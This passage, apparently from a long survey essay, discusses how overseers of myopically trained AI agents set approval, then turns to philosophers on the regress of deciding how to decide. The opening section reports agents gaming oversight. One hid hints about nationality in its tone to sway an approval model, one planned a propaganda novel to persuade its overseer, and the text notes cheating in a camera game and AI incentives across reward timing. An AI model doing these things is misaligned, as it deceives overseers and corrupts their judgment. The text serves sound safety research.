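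The size of the loss depends on the overseer. If the overseer's approval equals the true value of the future under the best possible policy, the agent behaves optimally while looking only one step ahead. If it equals the value of continuing as an expert would, the agent does at least as well as the expert. To give either kind of approval, the overseer must already have decided how much later outcomes count.

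Program B, one of the two hospital programs from the beginning, gives up 6 units of utility a month for a year to improve its models of disease, then gains 1 unit a month. If each month of study contributes equally, it adds a twelfth of a unit to every month after the first year. An agent that looks one month ahead will study only if the overseer's approval for a month of study is worth more than 6 units. Without discounting, the overseer should give that much approval only if he counts more than 72 months of later benefits. He therefore needs a discount factor or a final date, even though the agent no longer does.

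The overseer could avoid the estimate by waiting to see what happens, but this brings the original problem back. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a separate, unchanging model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the other model responded to the hints. If the overseer bases approval entirely on the real final outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

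The overseer can instead ask for better predictions, for example by commissioning research or opening a prediction market. But traders who noticed the hidden hints about nationality would predict a high reward, and he might approve the summary without knowing why the prediction was high. Careful prediction also takes effort, so he has to decide how much effort to put into predictions about each action.

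It is also hard to decide how much the agent should tell its overseer. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Richard Ngo in which an agent plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. The propaganda may persuade the overseer to approve the plan if he reads it, but he can't judge what effect the novel will have if he doesn't.

Heath tested approval computed by learned models. He trained one simple classifier to estimate the chance of intended behaviour in the camera game and another to estimate the chance of cheating, and used the difference as approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath acknowledges, an agent that rarely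 completes the task has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

In February 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised the problem that the reward for an episode could be given long after the episode ends. Researchers usually assume that developers give it when the episode ends, but a future AI, for instance, might promise to reward present systems for helping it. A system that wanted the highest reward for its present episode, whenever it came, would then have a reason to care who controls the rewards years from now.

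## Philosophers on whether the regress is real, 1991 to 2026

An overseer who approves or rejects an agent's actions has to decide how carefully to predict their effects, and he could deliberate about that decision too. Engineers mostly look for a way to stop such a series early with little effort. The philosopher Holly Smith (1991) asked, in the subtitle of *Deciding How to Decide*, whether there is a regress problem at all.

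In its most ambitious form, the regress is an argument that nobody with limited resources ever decides rationally:

1. An agent reaches every decision by some procedure, even if he only acts on a first impression.
2. A decision is rational only if the agent also decided to use that procedure.
3. The decision to use the procedure must itself be rational.
4. Each decision about a procedure is a new one, so the series never circles back or comes to rest.
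5. An agent with limited resources can make only finitely many decisions.
6. Therefore, no decision by such an agent is rational.

The conclusion follows because every rational decision would need another rational decision behind it, without end. Premises 1 and 5 are hard to dispute, so anyone who thinks people sometimes decide rationally has to reject premise 2, 3 or 4.

In a parallel argument about beliefs, every belief needs another to justify it. Some epistemologists reply that certain beliefs need no further support, which corresponds to rejecting premise 2. Others say that beliefs can support one another, which corresponds to rejecting premise 4. A few accept an endless chain of justifications but say that nobody has to go through it. Applied to decisions, this last view would mean that there must be a good reason to use the procedure, but the agent need not have made any decision about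 using it.

Lipman's theorem is a reason to reject premise 4, because it implies that higher levels eventually stop adding options. But the recommended rule for Mongin's firm keeps changing, which is a reason to accept the premise in at least some cases.

Premise 2 looks the weakest. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road acts rationally, though he never decided to rely on his reflexes. One such case refutes the conclusion that no decision is ever rational. But if a man chose his surgeon by tossing a coin, it would be odd to excuse him just because he never decided to use a coin. Someone who rejects premise 2 still has to explain why the driver's decision is rational and the other man's isn't.

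### Thorstad's two paradoxes

Thorstad approaches the regress by asking which decision an agent actually faces. Suppose a woman is deciding how much to save for retirement this year. At the lowest level, her options are amounts of money. As in Lipman's construction, each higher level adds ways of deliberating about the options below it.

He requires a solution to identify the problem that the agent faces, show that this problem usually has a rational answer, and explain how a limited agent could face such a problem. The last requirement is hard to meet far up the series. The effort of solving each problem grows quickly with the level and the benefits soon shrink, so the higher problems look less and less like anything a person deals with.

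His other paradox is that rational deliberation may lead to an irrational act. A woman who needs a hotel room for a conference decides to take the first one she finds that costs less than 150 dollars, is within five miles, has three stars and serves a continental breakfast. She rejects an excellent room at 100 dollars because it is six miles away, and books a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range.

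Her method has three weaknesses. A 149-dollar room counts the same as a 1-dollar room; features she didn't list, such as a rewards programme, don't count; and a strength in one respect can't make up for a shortfall in another. Her method may still be the right one. Suppose comparing every hotel would take time worth 30 dollars to her and would on average find a room worth 20 dollars more. She is then 10 dollars better off on average if she skips the comparison. But this time she has passed up a room she had more reason to book, and she would probably change her mind if somebody pointed that room out to her.

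The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort it takes. Thorstad wants to avoid this conclusion but also explain why it is tempting.

### Lowering the standard

One response is to require less of a rational act. Michael Slote proposed in 1984 that an act is right if its results are good enough, even if another act would have had better results. A shopper choosing among artisanal vinegars can then buy any affordable bottle with the right flavour, without spending half an hour looking for the best. By this standard, the woman at the hotel both deliberated and acted rationally because her room is satisfactory, so the second paradox no longer arises.

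Thorstad objects that this permits too much. In an example of Slote's, a woman sells her home for a satisfactory price although she could get more with no extra delay or risk. She seems to have no reason to turn the extra money down, since she could at least give it to charity.

Thorstad also points out that people who learn of such mistakes usually take them back, which they would have no reason to do if a satisfactory act were fully rational. His most serious example is a mother so busy with work, food and her children's schooling that she gives little thought to a loan. She can't repay it, and the family loses its home. Thorstad thinks that her family may blame her, and concludes that she acted irrationally even though she divided her attention sensibly. This is his least persuasive example, because her family might well stop blaming her once they understood how little attention she had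 to spare. Slote could also deny that an act that ends in eviction was ever satisfactory.

Jon Elster applied the idea to the regress in 1983. He held that at some level the agent should stop deliberating and settle for an option that is good enough, and that this can be fully rational. He therefore rejects premise 2 of the argument above, because such a decision needs no further decision behind it.

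Thorstad agrees that the agent should stop somewhere but says that Elster has not shown why stopping is rational. An agent who acts without deliberating has no guarantee of a satisfactory result. If he deliberates by satisficing, he has to set an aspiration level, order the options and decide when to lower that level. People often deliberate about each of these, so the regress continues. A guarantee is too much to ask, since a rational decision can turn out badly, but the agent still needs some reason to expect a satisfactory result, and Elster's proposal does not provide one.

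### Letting the act inherit its rationality

According to the response that Thorstad calls indirection, an act is rational if it results from rational deliberation. He traces this response to Simon and reports that most researchers on bounded rationality accept it. On this view, if satisficing was the rational way to look for a hotel, booking the resulting room was rational even if the room was poor.

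Simon's version avoids the regress if an appropriate procedure is enough and the agent need not have chosen it. Others extend the idea to higher levels of reasoning. On one extension, the agent should take the best option on Lipman's completed menu, and everything that follows from that option is rational. On another, an act is rational if rational choice at every level above a certain point leads to it. Both reject premise 4, because the higher levels eventually stop making a difference. Thorstad doubts the second extension because Mongin found such agreement between levels only for procedures that give the same act in every situation. These procedures are usually irrational because they ignore evidence.

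His main objection does not depend on these theorems. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many intelligent people answer 10 cents because they take "$1 more than" to mean "$1" and subtract.

Thorstad argues that these people may be managing their thinking rationally. They seem to notice the risk, since they take longer over this question than over versions without the trap and feel less sure of the answer. But checking every first impression would take too much effort. Suppose a check takes effort worth 2 cents, first impressions are wrong on one such question in fifty, and an error costs 50 cents. Trusting first impressions then loses an average of 1 cent per question, so it is better not to check, even though some mistakes get through.

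On the indirect view, someone who trusted his first impression for this reason, and then bet on 10 cents, did nothing irrational. Thorstad thinks that this person's policy on checking was sound, but that he reasoned badly and made an irrational bet. This judgment is incompatible with the indirect view, on which the rationality of everything below the top level depends only on the rationality of what is above it.

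A defender could answer that the belief is false but not irrational, since careful people also make mistakes. Thorstad's best reply is that this person has all the information he needs and could find the answer in a few seconds. That reply is convincing for the bat-and-ball problem, but less so for longer calculations.

### A separate standard for each level

Thorstad's own solution, which he calls level separation, combines three claims. First, acts, deliberations and choices of how to deliberate must each meet their own standard, and none is rational or irrational because another is. Second, the standard is always to do what is best, not just what is good enough. Third, philosophers should pay at least as much attention to the rationality of deliberation as to the rationality of acts.

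The woman was therefore rational to satisfice but irrational to book the room. The time that deliberation takes counts when comparing ways of deliberating, but not when comparing rooms. Thorstad says people are tempted to call the booking rational because they rightly want to defend how she reached it. His third claim can also affect what people owe one another. Someone who thinks that only a person's own irrational choices can justify losing a home must decide whether the mother's irrational choice of loan counts against her or her rational use of attention protects her.

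Under level separation, premises 2 and 3 are false, so the regress argument fails. If an act is rational whenever it is the best one, it doesn't matter whether the agent chose a procedure, or chose it well. Each level has its own problem and answer, and the agent doesn't have to solve them all together. At the twelfth level the answer is probably to do nothing, because deliberation that far up would take too much effort and be too unreliable.

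This is a good answer to the claim that no limited agent can act rationally, but it does not show an agent when to stop reasoning. Suppose the woman's records of past trips would show, if she worked through them, that one method of searching for hotels is worth 50 dollars to her and another 53, but working through them would cost her 5 dollars. She should leave the records alone. If she then uses the first method, her decision not to check was rational but her search was irrational, because her own evidence favoured the other method. Thorstad accepts verdicts of this kind. Even so, to pick a search by his standard for searches, she would have had to spend 5 dollars to gain 3. She also needs some thought to know that checking would cost too much, and whether that thought was worthwhile is a question for the next level.

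Combined with the usual laws of probability, his standard for acts brings back Savage's difficulty, that the only rational bet on a remote digit of π is the correct one. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, says that theories of bounded rationality should respect the principle that a person ought to do only what he can do. The bettor can put his money on the correct digit, since that takes no more skill than betting on any other, but he can't find out which digit it is. If the principle concerns only his ability to place the bet, level separation keeps perfect rationality as the standard for acts. If it also concerns his ability to find the digit, the standard for acts has to take account of the agent's limits in deliberation, and the two levels are no longer fully separate.

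Thorstad borrows a case from Abelard Podgorski that raises a similar doubt. When new evidence arrives, a person needs time to revise her belief, and few would call her irrational in the meantime. Podgorski suggests first asking how she should deliberate about the evidence, then allowing her as much time as that takes. Thorstad uses the case to show that questions about deliberation often come first. But if Podgorski is right, whether she may still hold her old belief depends on how she should deliberate, and a strict separation rules out that kind of dependence.

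### How many levels does an agent face?

Thorstad's solution also relies on the idea that people face only the first few levels, because they can't respond as rational agents to considerations at higher levels. He allows that some Bayesians may think people face infinitely many. People also don't have to analyse the levels they do face. On one increasingly popular account, they choose how to deliberate mostly by attending to feelings, such as a sense that an answer is wrong.

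How many levels a person can reach is partly a question for psychology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about beliefs. If experiments showed that people couldn't check even twelve beliefs for consistency, perhaps rationality wouldn't require them to. The comparison supports Thorstad, since few people have ever deliberated at the fifth level. But people who can't deliberate well at the third level may still be able to ask a third-level question, for example by wondering whether they spend too long choosing methods.

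A machine's designer decides how many levels of metareasoning it has. Protos has one, and its builders could have added another. They can't cite the machine's limits as the reason they stopped at one, because they set those limits.

The feelings are also an uncertain guide. In the bat-and-ball problem, many people sense that something may be wrong and still answer 10 cents. On Thorstad's account this may be rational, because checking whenever one feels uneasy could take too much effort. But then a person can't tell from the feeling alone when to check.

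### *Inquiry under Bounds* and its critics

Before he published a book on the subject, Thorstad replied to Jennifer Carr, who had argued in 2022 that theories of bounded rationality make rationality depend heavily on convention or context. By a convention she means a pattern of behaviour that helps people coordinate, though a different pattern would have worked as well. Her example is Sinan Dogramaci's view that people call beliefs rational or irrational to get one another to follow shared rules, so that they can trust each other's testimony. Many sets of rules would work equally well, and people with limited minds can use only a few of them.

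The charge of conventionality matters to the regress because a stopping point based on convention alone would be arbitrary. Thorstad grants that Dogramaci's view makes rationality conventional but denies that bounded rationality has to. One can instead rank ways of thinking by how accurate or coherent the resulting beliefs are, or by how much good they do. This answers the objection as far as ranking goes, but he still has to choose among these standards, and they can imply different stopping points.

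In *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024), he chooses the last. He defends a form of consequentialism, the view that what is right depends on how much good it promotes, and applies it to inquiry as well as to acts. An inquiry is right if it is the best option, and rational if the inquirer also pursues it in response to the reasons she has. Which option is best depends on her evidence, not on how things turn out. The probabilities used to judge this come from all her evidence and may differ from what she expects, as The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)* explains. The view also includes level separation.

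Three philosophers responded to the book in Syndicate's online symposium (*Symposium Introduction*). None of them discusses the regress directly, but their objections are relevant to how well level separation can handle it.

Z Quanbeck argues that the standard is too demanding. If people should always pursue the inquiry that does the most good, they shouldn't spend time on celebrity gossip when they could be learning how to help others. Most inquirers would then be highly irrational, whereas Thorstad set out to show that many apparent biases are rational. Similarly, satisficing may be the best way to look for a hotel room, but the person looking might have done far more good by spending the time on something else. Quanbeck suggests recognising several kinds of rationality, so that an inquiry could be rational as a way of learning the truth, or of serving the inquirer's own goals, even if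 it was not the best use of her time.

Thorstad distinguishes two complaints. The first is that people can't easily tell what the theory requires. He replies that every theory that requires choosing the best option has this problem, and that people can often find good options even when they can't find the best. The second is that the theory requires too much sacrifice. He replies that a consequentialist can accept the sacrifice, modify the theory, or argue that it requires less than it seems to. For gossip, the answer probably depends on how much knowledge and entertainment people get from it.

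Thorstad also thinks that several kinds of rationality would make matters worse. If there were a separate rationality of learning, he says, it might require everyone to live like Derek Parfit, who ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth.

Thorstad's reply to the first complaint matters most for the regress. He accepts that people with many options will often fail to find the best one and so will act wrongly, which suggests that he would also accept the verdict about the digit of π. This position is consistent, since a standard can be correct even if people can't apply it. But if people can usually find only good options, in practice they will do much as Elster advised and stop at one that seems good enough. Thorstad will call that choice rational only if it is also the best.

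Alexandra Peláez asks what makes an inquiry good as an inquiry. Investigating a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but a person can still do it well or badly, depending on how they weigh the counterevidence and whether they use reliable sources. Thorstad replies that this may be true but doesn't conflict with his view, because a good example of an inquiry need not be a rational one. Peláez's standards would give another reason to reject premise 3, since we can apply them without knowing whether the inquirer was right to begin. They are less useful for deciding when to stop, because a person could meet them throughout a twenty-year investigation of a conspiracy theory.

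Jeremy Shipley, who is largely sympathetic to Thorstad's view, holds that only evidence can count as a reason for a belief, but that practical and moral considerations can affect how much evidence is enough. A physician might reasonably want more evidence before believing that a patient can tolerate a dangerous drug than before believing the same of a harmless one. Thorstad considers this compatible with his view but doesn't endorse it. He mentions the objection that practical stakes affect what a person should accept for some purpose, not what she should believe. If the cost of gathering evidence could also affect how much is enough, Shipley's proposal would bring the levels closer together, because that cost would help settle both when to stop inquiring and whether the resulting belief is justified.

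### Choosing a procedure now

Suppose the woman with the retirement savings has one evening. She can save a tenth of her income by rule of thumb, work through a spreadsheet, or first read about which method would suit her better.

If she follows Elster, she can use any method that seems good enough, but she has to decide what good enough means. If she follows the indirect view, she should use the method she would rationally choose, so she has to look one level up. On Lipman's version she doesn't have to, because she may take whichever option seems best at the moment, but she has no protection if her impression is wrong. On level separation, she should use the method with the highest expected value on her evidence. If it would take her all evening to work out which method that is, the best choice one level up may be to stop comparing and use the rule of thumb. That is sensible advice, but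 to follow it she has to judge roughly how much the comparison is worth and trust that judgment without checking it.

Loui (2013), in *Defeasible Decisions*, describes such trust differently. He treats the analysis of a decision as defeasible reasoning, whose conclusions stand until a better argument overturns them, and he considers the regress of decisions about decisions within this framework. The woman could then start by concluding that she should save a tenth, and keep that conclusion unless she found an argument against it. She would always have a conclusion to act on when the evening ended, though she could still reasonably wonder whether to keep looking for objections. Loui says that work on the details had barely begun.

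She may also doubt the philosophers' theories, and this starts a regress even if thinking takes no time or effort. If she is unsure which theory is right, she needs a rule for deciding under that uncertainty, and she may be unsure of that rule too. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine calls a version of this in ethics the Guidance Regress Problem. Its author wanted morality to guide action, but if it must guide people through every doubt about what to do, there seems to be no level at which they can stop.

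Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, identifies conditions under which such a series converges. In an invented example, one theory values an evening with the spreadsheet at 8 and another values it at 2, while both value the rule of thumb at 3.5. One rule for combining the theories takes the midpoint, which is 5. A more cautious rule goes only a third of the way up from the lower value, which gives 4. Unsure which rule to use, she applies both rules to 5 and 4 and gets 4.5 and 4.33. Further repetition brings the values closer and closer to 4.4.

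She can stop well before that. Both rules already give the spreadsheet a value above 3.5, and as long as every later value lies between the earlier ones, no higher level can change her choice. This is better guidance than telling her to stop somewhere, because it gives her a reason to stop at a particular level. But it works only if she can put the theories' values on a common scale and the higher-level rules stay within the range. It also leaves out the time she spends calculating. If she doubts that she should combine the values this way at all, the example doesn't help her further. One response is to hold that at least one norm applies to her whatever she thinks of it, which means rejecting premise 2 for decisions she makes by following that norm.
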